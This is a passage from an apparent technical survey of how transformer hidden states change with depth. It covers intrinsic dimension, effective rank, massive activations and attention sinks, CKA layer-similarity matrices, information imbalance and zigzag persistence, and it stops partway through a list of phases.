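To test the formula, Osman and colleagues built 11 sets of 10,000 texts from WikiText, with from one to 10,000 different final nouns per set. They measured the dimension at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512. When they plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided and changed regime where the formula predicted. The same happened in seven other models and with a different estimator. Sets with more nouns had a lower dimension in the local regime and a higher one, up to a ceiling, in the global regime.

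The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so it is probably not just a product of repeated final words. Late peaks are less reliable. At the transition between regimes, a sharp second peak appeared in the later layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to a change of regime with depth. In early and middle layers, nearly all of a point's closest neighbours shared its final word, but for the most varied sets this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers. An estimate at a fixed k can therefore move from the local regime to the global one as depth increases.

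Ordinary text mixes the two regimes even within a layer. If 5% of 10,000 texts end in "the", all 64 nearest neighbours of each of those 500 points can be among the other 499, while a point for a rare word has too few matches for this. This kind of effect could partly explain the late second peak in Cheng and colleagues' five models, though the new experiments did not test that. Computing at each layer the share of neighbours with the same final word would help settle the question.

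### What the estimators measure

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise in estimated intrinsic dimension in the early layers cannot be a rise in the true intrinsic dimension, because a neural network layer can't increase it.

Their proof relies on networks computing Lipschitz functions, which never stretch the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Such a function can bend, stretch or flatten a line, but can't turn it into a filled square. Linear maps, normalisation and the usual non-linear functions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard attention isn't Lipschitz in general, but it is when its inputs are bounded. The true dimension therefore can't rise from one layer to the next.

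The estimate can rise anyway. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 100 units long and 0.01 units wide, they are about 0.1 units apart along the strip. Each point's nearest neighbours therefore lie along its length, and TwoNN gives about 1. If the next layer stretches the width 10,000 times, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, but the original strip is too narrow for TwoNN to detect its width.

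The proof doesn't fully cover last-token clouds, because it applies to a layer's whole input, and the last token's new state depends on the previous states of every token in the text. Texts of equal length with the same final token start from a single point at that position, so their cloud there has dimension zero. Attention then brings in information from the rest of the text, so the cloud at the last position can gain dimensions even if the states of all the positions together do not. The same goes for averages over tokens.

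A second argument by Schulte and Rügamer avoids this problem. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible texts are countable, and so are the hidden states at any layer. A countable set of points has mathematical dimension zero. Strictly speaking, then, the intrinsic dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero at every layer, and estimates of ten or twenty cannot be correct.

This argument is valid, but it concerns the limit as neighbourhoods shrink to nothing. Grains of sand spread over a table also have dimension zero in this sense, though it is still useful to know that they lie on a flat surface. Facco and colleagues made a similar distinction when they introduced TwoNN. In a simulation of a large molecule, the strict dimension is three times the number of atoms, but chemists want to know how many directions the molecule moves in appreciably. On that view, the estimates describe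 the cloud at a particular scale, and they can rise with depth. The argument still rules out the stronger claim that they recover the dimension of an underlying surface on which the hidden states lie.

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the rise. They ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B and found the usual rise in the early layers. Distances to neighbours grew with depth, and in the early layers the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If distances of 10 and 11 both grow by 20, their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.03, which raises the estimated dimension. Growth of the hidden states alone cannot explain the rise, because multiplying both distances by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged.

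Neither the number of coordinates nor the similarity between states explains the peak, either. Every layer of these models has 4,096 coordinates, and the average cosine similarity between the states of different prompts barely changed with depth, staying near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. But an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is divided among directions rose and fell in much the same way as the estimated dimension, both in these three models and in several image models. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, but it suggests that the peak can be described more plainly as the layers where the variance of the hidden states is spread over the most directions.

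## Measuring how variance is spread: effective rank and compression in the middle layers

Intrinsic dimension depends on the distances between neighbouring points. It is simpler to count the directions that carry the variance of the whole cloud of points, which takes one standard matrix calculation and no choice of scale. For the tokens of a single text, this count often dips in the middle layers, although one token can cause much of the dip. Estimates of intrinsic dimension tend to be high in those same layers.

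### From singular values to effective rank

Put the cloud into a matrix X, with one row per point and one column per coordinate. The singular values of X, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ..., measure how far the cloud extends along a series of perpendicular directions, longest first. Squaring them and dividing by their total gives each direction's share of the variance:

p_j = σ_j² / Σ σ_i²

These shares make up the covariance spectrum. Strictly speaking, they are shares of variance only if one first subtracts the average point from every row, and some researchers skip this step. Three common measures summarise the spectrum:

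anisotropy = p_1

matrix entropy H = −Σ p_j log p_j

effective rank = exp(H)

If 31 directions have equal shares of the variance, H is log 31 and the effective rank is 31. If one direction takes 97% and the other thirty split the remaining 3% equally, H is 0.030 + 0.207 = 0.237 and the effective rank is only about 1.3, even though all 31 directions still carry some variance.

Effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) uses the squared singular values, as above. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses the unsquared ones, which gives 10.6 instead of 1.3 in the second example. It also states that its version can never exceed exp(H), but the inequality is reversed, as the example shows.

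The effective rank of a cloud cannot exceed its number of points, so longer texts can have higher effective ranks. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the entropy H by its maximum. For a text of 100 tokens, a normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to an effective rank of 10.

### Why effective rank can fall while intrinsic dimension rises

If a cloud of points varies equally in 31 directions and one of them is stretched 31-fold, that direction then carries 97% of the variance and the effective rank drops from 31 to 1.3. A nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension hardly changes if the cloud has thousands of points, because many points still lie close to any given point along the stretched direction, and the other 30 directions determine which of them is nearest. If a layer stretches one direction in this way and also adds a little independent variation in new directions,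 the intrinsic dimension can rise while the effective rank falls.

Effective rank can also be much higher than intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds through 20 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its effective rank can be close to 20 because no single direction accounts for much of its variance.

The choice of representations to compare may matter even more than the choice of measure. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer found a matching rise and fall in entropy, both by comparing different texts. The studies that report a valley mostly compare the tokens within one text, usually including the first token.

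### The middle-layer valley and downstream tasks

Skean and colleagues measured the matrix entropy of the tokens in each WikiText prompt for three models with different architectures. In Pythia-410M, a decoder-only transformer, entropy dropped markedly in the middle layers. It stayed high throughout BERT-base. In Mamba-370M, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention, entropy varied less across the layers than in Pythia.

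Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models had deeper valleys. In Pythia-410M, the valley deepened over training while the earliest layers settled quickly. Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at intermediate points inside each layer and found that the outputs of attention and the MLP were only mildly compressed. The sharp drop appeared once the model added these outputs to the residual stream.

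*Layer by Layer* then used each layer's output as a text embedding for 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. On nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer beat the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. In slides for a conference talk on the paper, Skean (2025) recommends trying the layers at 20–70% of depth and using prompt entropy to find the best ones in models like Pythia.

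The advice to try middle layers is well supported, but the evidence that compression makes them useful is weaker. BERT and Mamba also did best at intermediate layers, though they lacked Pythia's deep entropy valley. The image model AIMv2 had an entropy valley but no advantage in its middle layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that embedding performance followed a clear pattern across depth without consistent compression. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found that in Evo, a model trained on DNA, the best layer for embeddings came just before compression fully set in.

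Skean and colleagues report strong correlations between prompt entropy and task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. But any two curves that bend near the middle of the same model will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state grow to thousands of times the typical size. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that these massive activations occur at coordinates 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2. They can also occur in the hidden states of delimiter tokens such as full stops.

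Massive activations are nearly constant from text to text. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a test by Mingjie Sun and colleagues in which setting these activations to zero badly damaged the model, while setting them to their average over many texts made almost no difference. The model therefore depends on these activations being large, but they carry very little information about the text.

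Massive activations usually appear together with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. Softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add. The first token's value vector is often close to zero, so a head can attend to it and add almost nothing to the residual stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that normalisation turns a vector with a few enormous coordinates into a sparse, almost constant one, which gives the heads a stable target.

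Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a massive activation must also lower the matrix entropy. The square of the largest singular value is the largest sum of squared projections of the rows onto any one direction. Choosing the direction of the first token x_0 gives a lower bound:

σ_1² ≥ M + αR

Here M is the squared length of x_0, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens, and α measures how closely those tokens align with x_0, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). Dividing by the total M + R, and writing c for M/R, gives

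p_1 ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. Then c is about 1,001, and at least 99.9% of the total lies along one direction, even if α is zero. The effective rank is at most about 1.015, however varied the other 999 vectors are. A first vector only about 180 times as long as the others would be enough to reach the 97% in the earlier example.

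### Testing the mechanism

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, the length of the first token's vector and the sink rate on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The sink rate is the share of a layer's heads that, on average across positions, give the first token at least 30% of their attention. They tested Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B.

The length of the first token's vector typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 somewhere in layers 0 to 5. Entropy fell and the sink rate rose at about the same depth. Across the models, layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had a correlation of −0.9, and changes in length and the next layer's sink rate had a correlation of 0.58. Code, web prose and harder mathematics gave very similar curves. The researchers also saw the pattern in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but ran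 only one prompt on them.

Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance differently. All its token vectors start out very long, and the early layers shorten every one except the first token's.

In the main causal test, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated the MLP's contribution to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, where the massive activation normally forms. The first token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens. The sink rate fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero, and entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the activation builds up in several steps, and removing all of these steps eliminated the compression.

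The rise in entropy was largely predictable, since shortening a row that dominates the matrix removes the cause of the low value. The size of the rise is harder to interpret because the researchers give the ablation figures in bits, but their main plots of the intact models show normalised entropy. An entropy of 0.5 bits would mean an effective rank of about 1.4, so the tokens would still be highly concentrated after the ablation. If 0.5 is instead a fraction of the maximum, the effective rank for a 200-token problem would be about 14.

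The loss of the sinks is more informative, because the theorem doesn't predict it. Timing also supports the view that massive activations cause sinks. According to *Transient Reserves*, massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that sinks follow the onset of massive activations. It reports that removing the sink completely makes a model worse, but weakening it moderately can improve performance.

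Still, sinks don't always need massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that sinks survived in some models after the compression disappeared. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), changing how gradients flow through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

### Mix, Compress, Refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the rise and fall of the massive activation to divide the model into three phases. In the Mix phase (0–20% of depth), attention is spread over many tokens. The Compress phase (20–85%) begins when the massive activation appears. Many heads then attend mainly to the first token, so the layers move less information between positions. By the Refine phase (85–100%), the other tokens' vectors have grown until the first token's norm is less than ten times theirs. In most of the models, heads in this phase attend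 mainly to the current token or the one just before it. In Bloom, the only one of the six main models without rotary position encoding, attention spreads over many tokens again instead.

The percentages are rough averages. Mix lasts for about a fifth of Pythia 410M's depth, with the transition at layer 5 of 24. In Llama 3 8B, the activation forms in the first of 32 layers, so Mix covers at most about 3% of the depth. The boundary at 85% is gradual because the vectors for the other tokens start to lengthen at 40–60% of the depth.

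The phases also match task performance only loosely. Linear probes did best at 25–75% of depth, well inside Compress. But when the researchers applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the larger models stayed almost flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply. They considered this change but did not start a new phase there, because no massive activation appears or disappears at that point. Lad and colleagues used other measures and placed one of their boundaries near the midpoint. The two accounts therefore divide the same layers differently, and the Mix-Compress-Refine boundaries are best understood as marking changes in the size of the first token's representation relative to the rest.

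### What happens to the other tokens

The bound on entropy holds regardless of the other tokens, so when the measured entropy closely follows the bound, the valley reveals almost nothing about them. This happens in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, where the two curves nearly coincide.

The direct test is to delete the first token's row from X and recompute the entropy, leaving the model unchanged. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report this calculation. Their ablation is not a substitute, because attention heads that lose their sink must attend elsewhere, which also changes the other tokens' states.

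Indirect evidence suggests that the other tokens don't collapse. Viswanathan and colleagues found a peak in within-text dimension in Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and one long vector barely affects that peak. The other tokens can therefore vary in many directions locally while the first token keeps the effective rank of the whole cloud close to one.

The other tokens' vectors do point partly in the same direction. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.607 between pairs of tokens in trained GPT-2. If all the vectors are rescaled to the same length, the largest share p_1 is at least their average cosine similarity, so one direction would carry at least about 61% of the total. The first token's length doesn't affect this figure, but subtracting the average vector would remove much of the shared component. Viswanathan and colleagues also found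 that similarity rose with depth, which doesn't match a valley that closes again in the last layers.

Skean and colleagues' results are consistent with some compression among the other tokens. In their plot for Pythia-410M, normalised entropy stays at roughly half its maximum or higher even in the valley, which is far too high for a matrix that the first token dominates. They may have prepared the vectors differently, for instance by rescaling them. Repeating more of a prompt's tokens also lowered the entropy sharply in the middle layers, so their measure responds to tokens other than the first.

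The first-token problem remains after subtracting the average vector, and the subtraction can spread the effect to other tokens. Suppose the first token's vector in a 100-token text has length 1,000 and the others have length 1. The average vector then has a length of about 10. Subtracting it removes only about 2% of the first token's contribution to the total variance, but adds the same component to every other token's vector, about ten times as long as the original.

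Eliasof's study of 14 models on 12 multiple-choice and similar benchmarks found that effective rank falls to a minimum at mid-depth and then expands. He interprets the expansion as the model comparing the answer options. His formula subtracts the average over all token positions, so a first token with massive activations could both produce the minimum and raise the measured covariance between options. However, the late structure varies with the type of task, which a constant first token would not explain by itself. Repeating the analysis without the first token would show how much of the pattern depends on it.

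Anyone running this check should remove the first token before subtracting the average. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some models have further sinks at other positions, so it is safer to remove every token whose vector is far longer than the median. If the valley then disappears, its edges mark where the massive activation starts and ends. Those layers may still form a phase in how attention moves information between tokens, but the valley is no longer evidence that the model compresses the meaning of the text.

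## Comparing layers with one another

Intrinsic dimension and effective rank each give one number per layer. Two layers can have the same intrinsic dimension but arrange the texts in completely different ways, so a flat stretch when either measure is plotted across layers doesn't show that the representation stays the same. To check whether it does, researchers compare the layers' point clouds directly.

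### The similarity matrix

The researcher records hidden states for the same texts at every layer and computes a similarity score for every pair of layers. A 32-layer model has 33 sets of hidden states, counting the input embeddings, which makes 528 distinct pairs. The scores fill a square grid with the layers along both sides. Most papers plot this grid as a heatmap, with brighter colours for more similar pairs. The diagonal is always brightest because each layer matches itself perfectly.

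Suppose a 32-layer model has sharp boundaries after layers 8 and 24. Layers 1 to 8 resemble one another and form a bright square in one corner of the grid. Layers 9 to 24 and 25 to 32 form two more bright squares along the diagonal, and the rest of the grid is dark. If the last layers arranged texts as the first ones did, there would also be a bright patch far from the diagonal. Comparing only neighbouring layers would miss this similarity.

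### Linear CKA

The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Let X hold the hidden states of N texts at one layer, with one row per text, and let Y hold the states of the same texts at another layer. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, one computes the dot product of every pair of texts, which gives an N × N table for each layer. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long vectors. An equivalent formula is

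CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling the whole set of activations does not change CKA. If a layer only rotated the activations, CKA between its input and output would be 1, even though the logit lens could give different predictions before and after. A block of layers with high CKA similarity can therefore contain a change of encoding.

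Stretching the cloud in one direction does change the score. If a cloud varies equally in 31 directions and one of them is stretched 31-fold, CKA between the two versions is only 0.19, although a linear probe could recover the same information from both. A score that also ignored stretching would be worse. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by all invertible linear maps cannot tell layers apart once the states vary in as many directions as there are texts, which can easily happen with 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates.

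CKA also tends to be too high when there are few texts. Each text has a large dot product with itself in both tables, so even unrelated clouds look alike. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) uses an estimator that leaves out these products, which lie on each table's diagonal, and corrects for the remaining bias.

### Blocks in language models

Lad and colleagues used this kind of estimator on last-token states from the Pile and published CKA matrices for 14 of their 16 models. They describe a block-like structure in the matrices and take this as a sign that adjacent layers share a type of computation. However, they used other measures to place the boundaries of their four stages, so the matrices are stronger evidence that layers form groups than that there are four groups.

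Brightness can't be compared across these plots because each model's plot has its own colour scale. The scale for GPT-2 Large starts at about 0.6 and the one for GPT-2 XL at about 0, so two layers with a CKA of 0.6 would look completely different in the GPT-2 Large plot and fairly similar in the GPT-2 XL plot. Counting blocks from the CKA values is therefore more reliable than counting them from the colours.

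In *Evolution of LLM Stages*, an undated project page, Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues compared layers of three Llama models using representational similarity analysis (RSA). This method from neuroscience also builds a table of similarities between texts at each layer and then compares the tables. They averaged the hidden states over each text's tokens. They describe the early layers as highly similar, the middle layers as diverse and the late layers as converging again. They give no figures for this, so it is weak evidence. The diversity they describe in the middle layers also fits poorly with the idea of a uniform middle phase.

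### How a few inputs can produce a block

The main objection to reading blocks as phases comes from work on image classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues computed CKA matrices for residual networks of different sizes, trained on small photographs. In the wider and deeper networks, a long run of layers formed one bright block. Smaller networks also developed a block when trained on less data.

To explain the blocks, they wrote CKA in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies, in order of variance:

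CKA(X, Y) = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j ⟨u_i, v_j⟩² / (√Σ λ_i² · √Σ μ_j²)

Here λ_i is the variance of X along its i-th component, and u_i is a unit vector giving each input's position along that component. μ_j and v_j are the same quantities for Y. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance at both layers, the other terms are negligible and CKA is close to ⟨u_1, v_1⟩².

Suppose two layers each have 31 components, of which the first carries 97% of the variance and the other thirty carry 0.1% each. If the layers share the first component but are unrelated in the other thirty, their CKA is still above 0.9999. Inside the blocks, the first component carried most of the variance, and neighbouring layers shared it. Removing it from the representations almost eliminated the blocks.

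Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, then traced the shared component to a small group of images. Most images lay close together along this component, but these were orders of magnitude farther out than the median. They had very long activation vectors and shared a simple feature, which was a blue background in one network and a white background in an identical network trained from a different random start. In the first network, plain blue images produced even larger activations, while plain white ones had much less effect.

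When the researchers left out the 10% of images that lay farthest along the component, the block disappeared in all three training runs of a 164-layer network. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They also trained networks with a penalty that applied when the first component carried more than 20% of the variance, which removed the block without reducing accuracy.

These experiments show that a large bright block can reflect how a network treats only a few per cent of its inputs. Such a block may still be meaningful. In the earlier study, Nguyen and colleagues could delete some layers inside a block with little loss of accuracy, and language models similarly tolerate the deletion of middle layers.

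### Checking for dominant inputs

Nguyen and colleagues note that language models need separate study because their training data are much larger and more varied. Still, there is reason to expect a similar problem, because a first token with a massive activation is this kind of dominant point in a cloud of all the tokens in one text. CKA would give a bright block across the layers where the activation persists, even if the representations of the other tokens changed.

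Last-token clouds may not be safe either, because a few texts that happen to end in a full stop or another token with a massive activation could dominate the cloud. Lad and colleagues used batches of 128 texts, in which a single extreme text could be enough. They do not report a test for this. One can run the test as follows:

1. Compute the first component's share of the variance at each layer. A high share throughout the block, and a low one elsewhere, is a warning sign.
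2. Choose a layer inside the block and plot every text's position along the first component. If a few texts lie far from the rest, look at what they have in common, such as their final token, length or language.
3. Remove the most extreme 1% of texts, then 10%, from every layer and recompute the matrix. Removing the same number of random texts serves as a control.
4. Put back all the texts, remove the first component from each layer instead, and recompute the matrix again.

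Rescaling every hidden state to the same length does not adequately replace the third step. In the image networks, a version of CKA based on cosine similarity gave weaker blocks than the linear version, but the dominant images still affected it. When Nguyen and colleagues removed those images, the blocks disappeared under every version of CKA they tested.

If a block in a language model disappears in step 3, what to conclude depends on which texts produced it. If those texts share only a final full stop, the block probably reflects massive activations. If they are all computer code, the model may really process code in a distinct phase, and any claim about a phase should be limited to code.

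### Drift that looks like a block

Even without dominant texts, neighbouring layers of a transformer should have similar representations, because each layer adds its output to a running sum. This produces a bright band along the diagonal of a layer-similarity heatmap, which can be hard to distinguish from a row of blocks.

If similarity falls by 5% with every layer of separation throughout the model, neighbouring layers have a similarity of 0.95, layers five apart 0.77, layers ten apart 0.60 and layers twenty apart 0.36. No layer marks a boundary between phases. But on a coarse colour scale, any run of five or six layers looks like a bright square, so a reader who expects four phases can see four in the plot.

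The similarity between two layers in a true block hardly depends on how far apart they are, but it drops if one of them is outside the block. A fair comparison therefore uses pairs with the same separation. If there is a boundary after layer 14, layers 10 and 14 might have a similarity of 0.9, while layers 13 and 17 have 0.4. Under steady drift, both pairs would have 0.81. Subtracting the average similarity for each separation from the matrix removes steady drift and leaves any blocks visible.

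Many real models probably fall between these extremes, drifting faster at some depths than others. A short stretch of fast drift separates two groups of similar layers, but its edges are gradual. It also helps to compute the matrix for an untrained copy of the model, and for each layer's own output, which doesn't contain the running sum. Some researchers compare other objects across layers, such as the subspaces from which a trained readout extracts its prediction, and the same distinction applies to the resulting matrices.

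### Information imbalance

CKA gives the same score in both directions. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether one layer's arrangement of the texts could predict another's when the reverse was not true, so they used a directional measure called information imbalance. For each text, one finds its nearest neighbour in space A and looks up that neighbour's rank in space B, where rank 1 is the nearest. Then

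Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of each text's nearest neighbour in A)

If neighbours in A are also nearest neighbours in B, the average rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is close to zero for a large sample. If A does not predict B at all, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. A low Δ therefore means that A predicts B well.

Four points on a line are enough to show that direction matters. In space A, the points a, b, c and d lie at 0, 1, 2.5 and 6. In space B, c has moved to 5 and the others have stayed where they were. The nearest neighbours of a, b and d are the same in both spaces, so each contributes a rank of 1. The nearest neighbour of c in A is b, which is only its second nearest in B. The nearest neighbour of c in B is d, which is its third nearest in A. So

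Δ(A → B) = (2/4) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.625

Δ(B → A) = (2/4) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 0.75

The difference can be much larger when one space has lost a distinction that the other retains. Imagine 50 English texts and their French translations. Layer A arranges them by topic and keeps the languages far apart, while layer B arranges them by topic alone. Each text's nearest neighbour in B is its translation. The 49 other texts in the same language are all closer in A, so the translation has rank 50 there and Δ(B → A) is 1. A text's nearest neighbour in A is the same-language text on the closest topic. If that text is typically third nearest in B, Δ(A → B) is only 0.06.

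Information imbalance uses ranks, so a few extreme texts have limited influence on it. In a large sample, 1% of the texts can contribute at most about 0.02 to Δ, however long their vectors are. This makes the measure a useful check on a block of layers found with CKA.

### Neighbours at the dimension peak

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to the same last-token clouds in which they had found a peak in intrinsic dimension. They began by testing how well neighbours in each layer predict neighbours in the first layer. Δ towards the first layer generally rose with depth and reached a local peak or plateau around the dimension peak. This means that texts that were nearest neighbours in the high-dimensional layers had been far apart in the first layer. The pattern was less clear in OLMo.

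The researchers conclude that these layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation and hold something more abstract. Their probes for surface features support this, but the imbalance result alone is weaker evidence. If the first layer here means the input embeddings, texts with the same final token have nearly the same representation there, so their order of closeness means little. A later layer could change that order, and so raise Δ, while still encoding the final token.

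Next, for each layer, they counted how many consecutive later layers it could predict with Δ of 0.1 or less. This count, which they call the forward scope, dipped at the dimension peak. Under steady drift, the scope would stay constant until too few layers remained. With a sharp boundary, it would fall by one at each layer leading up to the boundary and then jump. The dip shows that neighbourhoods change faster around the peak, which counts against steady drift but is compatible with a gradual transition.

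The threshold of 0.1 is also looser than it seems. With 10,000 texts, it allows an average rank of 500. That could mean every text's nearest neighbour now ranks about 500th, or that 90% of texts have kept their nearest neighbour and the former nearest neighbours of the rest now rank at random.

They also compared layers from different models. The peak layers of one model predicted neighbours in the peak layers of another, with Δ below 0.1. OPT's peak comes about ten layers later than the others', so equal relative depth doesn't fully explain the match. Some layers outside the peaks also matched, so a match between models doesn't identify a peak. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the other models' peak layers better than those models predicted theirs. Between Pythia and OPT, Δ was low and similar in both directions.

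The first layer became a better predictor of neighbours again in the layers close to the output. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model returns to surface-level information just before it outputs a word. Δ from each layer to the last layer had no clear relation to the main peak in dimension.

It is still uncertain how much these findings depend on the measure. The researchers tried three alternatives. RSA and the neighbourhood overlap that Valeriani and colleagues had used gave no interpretable result, but linear CKA broadly reproduced the matches between models. CKA and information imbalance have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it less likely that a few extreme texts produced the matches. No published CKA results confirm the findings on the first layer or on forward scope.

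## Tracking holes in the point cloud from layer to layer

CKA and information imbalance compare two layers at a time, whereas topological methods can track individual holes in the point cloud, such as the gap inside a ring of neighbouring texts, through all the layers. These methods record the layer where each hole appears and the layer where it disappears. Gardinazzi and colleagues used this approach to divide language models into four phases.

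### Holes, Betti numbers and persistence

A cloud of separate points has no loops until one chooses a rule for joining pairs of points with edges. One then fills in every triangle whose three edges are present, every tetrahedron whose six edges are present, and so on. Points, edges, triangles and tetrahedra are called simplices, and together they make up a simplicial complex.

Betti numbers count the holes of each dimension. β_0 is the number of separate pieces, β_1 the number of independent loops that nothing fills, and β_2 the number of enclosed cavities. *Hidden Holes* (Fitz, Romero and Schneider, 2024) compares a sphere with a torus, the surface of an inner tube. Both have one piece and one cavity. Any loop on the sphere can shrink to a point, so the sphere's β_1 is 0. On the torus, a loop around the ring and a loop around the tube can't shrink to a point, so the torus's β_1 is 2.

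The most common rule joins all pairs of points closer than some distance ε, which gives a Vietoris–Rips complex. No single ε is obviously right, so ordinary persistent homology raises ε from zero and records the values at which each hole appears (its birth) and fills in (its death). For example, if four points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides appear at ε = 1 and form a loop. At ε of about 1.41, the diagonals appear and the triangles fill in, filling the loop. Researchers usually treat holes that persist over a wide range of ε as structure and the rest as noise.

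Applied to a 32-layer model, this method gives a separate list of holes for each layer. The lists don't show whether a loop at layer 9 is the same as one at layer 8.

### How zigzag persistence links the layers

Zigzag persistence follows holes over depth instead of distance. Gardinazzi and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. At each layer, join every text's last-token state to its k nearest neighbours.
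2. Fill every triangle, tetrahedron and larger simplex whose edges are all present.
3. Between each pair of adjacent layers, insert their intersection, which contains only the simplices present in both.
4. Follow each hole through the sequence: layer 1, the intersection of layers 1 and 2, layer 2, and so on.

Usually neither of the complexes at two adjacent layers contains the other. Both contain their intersection, so the algorithm uses the intersection to match holes across the two layers. Using unions instead would give the same information.

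Suppose the neighbour graph links texts A, B, C and D in a ring, with no diagonals, from layer 5 to layer 8. The link between D and A is missing at layer 4, so the hole is born at layer 5. The four links are also present in the intersections between these layers, so the method counts one hole from layer 5 to layer 8, not a new one at each layer. At layer 9, A and C become neighbours. The intersection of layers 8 and 9 still contains only the ring, but in layer 9 itself the diagonal completes the triangles ABC and ACD. Both triangles are filled in, so the hole dies after a lifetime of four layers.

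The hole would also die if the link between C and D broke at layer 9, though it would then already be gone in the intersection. Gardinazzi and colleagues move any birth or death at an intersection forward to the next layer of the model, so both cases count as deaths at layer 9.

A hole can persist even when the texts around it change. If a fifth text, E, became a neighbour of B, C and D at layer 7, the triangles BCE and CDE would fill, and the ring A–B–E–D would enclose the same hole. C could then move away at layer 8 without closing the hole.

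*Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) explains that an ordinary bar records a hole's birth and death in a complex that only grows, while a zigzag bar covers a stretch of a sequence in which the complex can grow or shrink. A long zigzag bar therefore means that some neighbour relations lasted through many layers, even if the hole is small.

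Lifetimes also depend heavily on how often individual links break. If each link independently has a 90% chance of surviving a step, all four links of a ring have only a 66% chance of surviving. Much of what the method measures may therefore be the turnover of nearest neighbours, which neighbourhood overlap measures more simply. Computing both on the same hidden states would show what tracking holes adds.

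### Four models and two curves

Gardinazzi and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers. Their texts came from four sources: film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the Pile, mathematics problems and computer code. They used subsets of 500 texts and tried values of k from 1 to 15. One-dimensional holes, or loops, were by far the most common kind, and k = 4 gave the largest total number of holes, so the main results cover loops at k = 4. The method is practical on ordinary research hardware, since a run on 10,000 points with k = 10 took about two hours on one server processor.

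Two curves over depth summarise the holes. The first, births' relative frequency, shows how much each layer contributes to creating new holes. It weights every hole by its lifetime raised to a power α. With α = −1, a hole that lasts one layer counts ten times as much as one that lasts ten layers. With α = 2, it counts a hundredth as much.

The second, inter-layer persistence, starts from Z(l, l′), the share of holes alive at layer l that are also alive at layer l′ and at every layer between them. If layer 5 has 100 holes and 30 of them are still present at layer 8, Z(5, 8) is 0.3. The curve is a weighted average over all the other layers:

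persistence at layer l = Σ |l − l′|^α · Z(l, l′) / Σ |l − l′|^α

A negative α gives more weight to nearby layers and so to short-lived holes, while a positive α gives more weight to distant layers.

From these curves the researchers infer four phases:

- In the early layers, many short-lived holes form. Births weighted towards short lifetimes peak here and then decline, which suggests that the texts quickly change their relative positions.
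- In the middle layers, births of long-lived holes peak, and so does persistence at α = 2. Many neighbour relations now last for a long stretch of the model.
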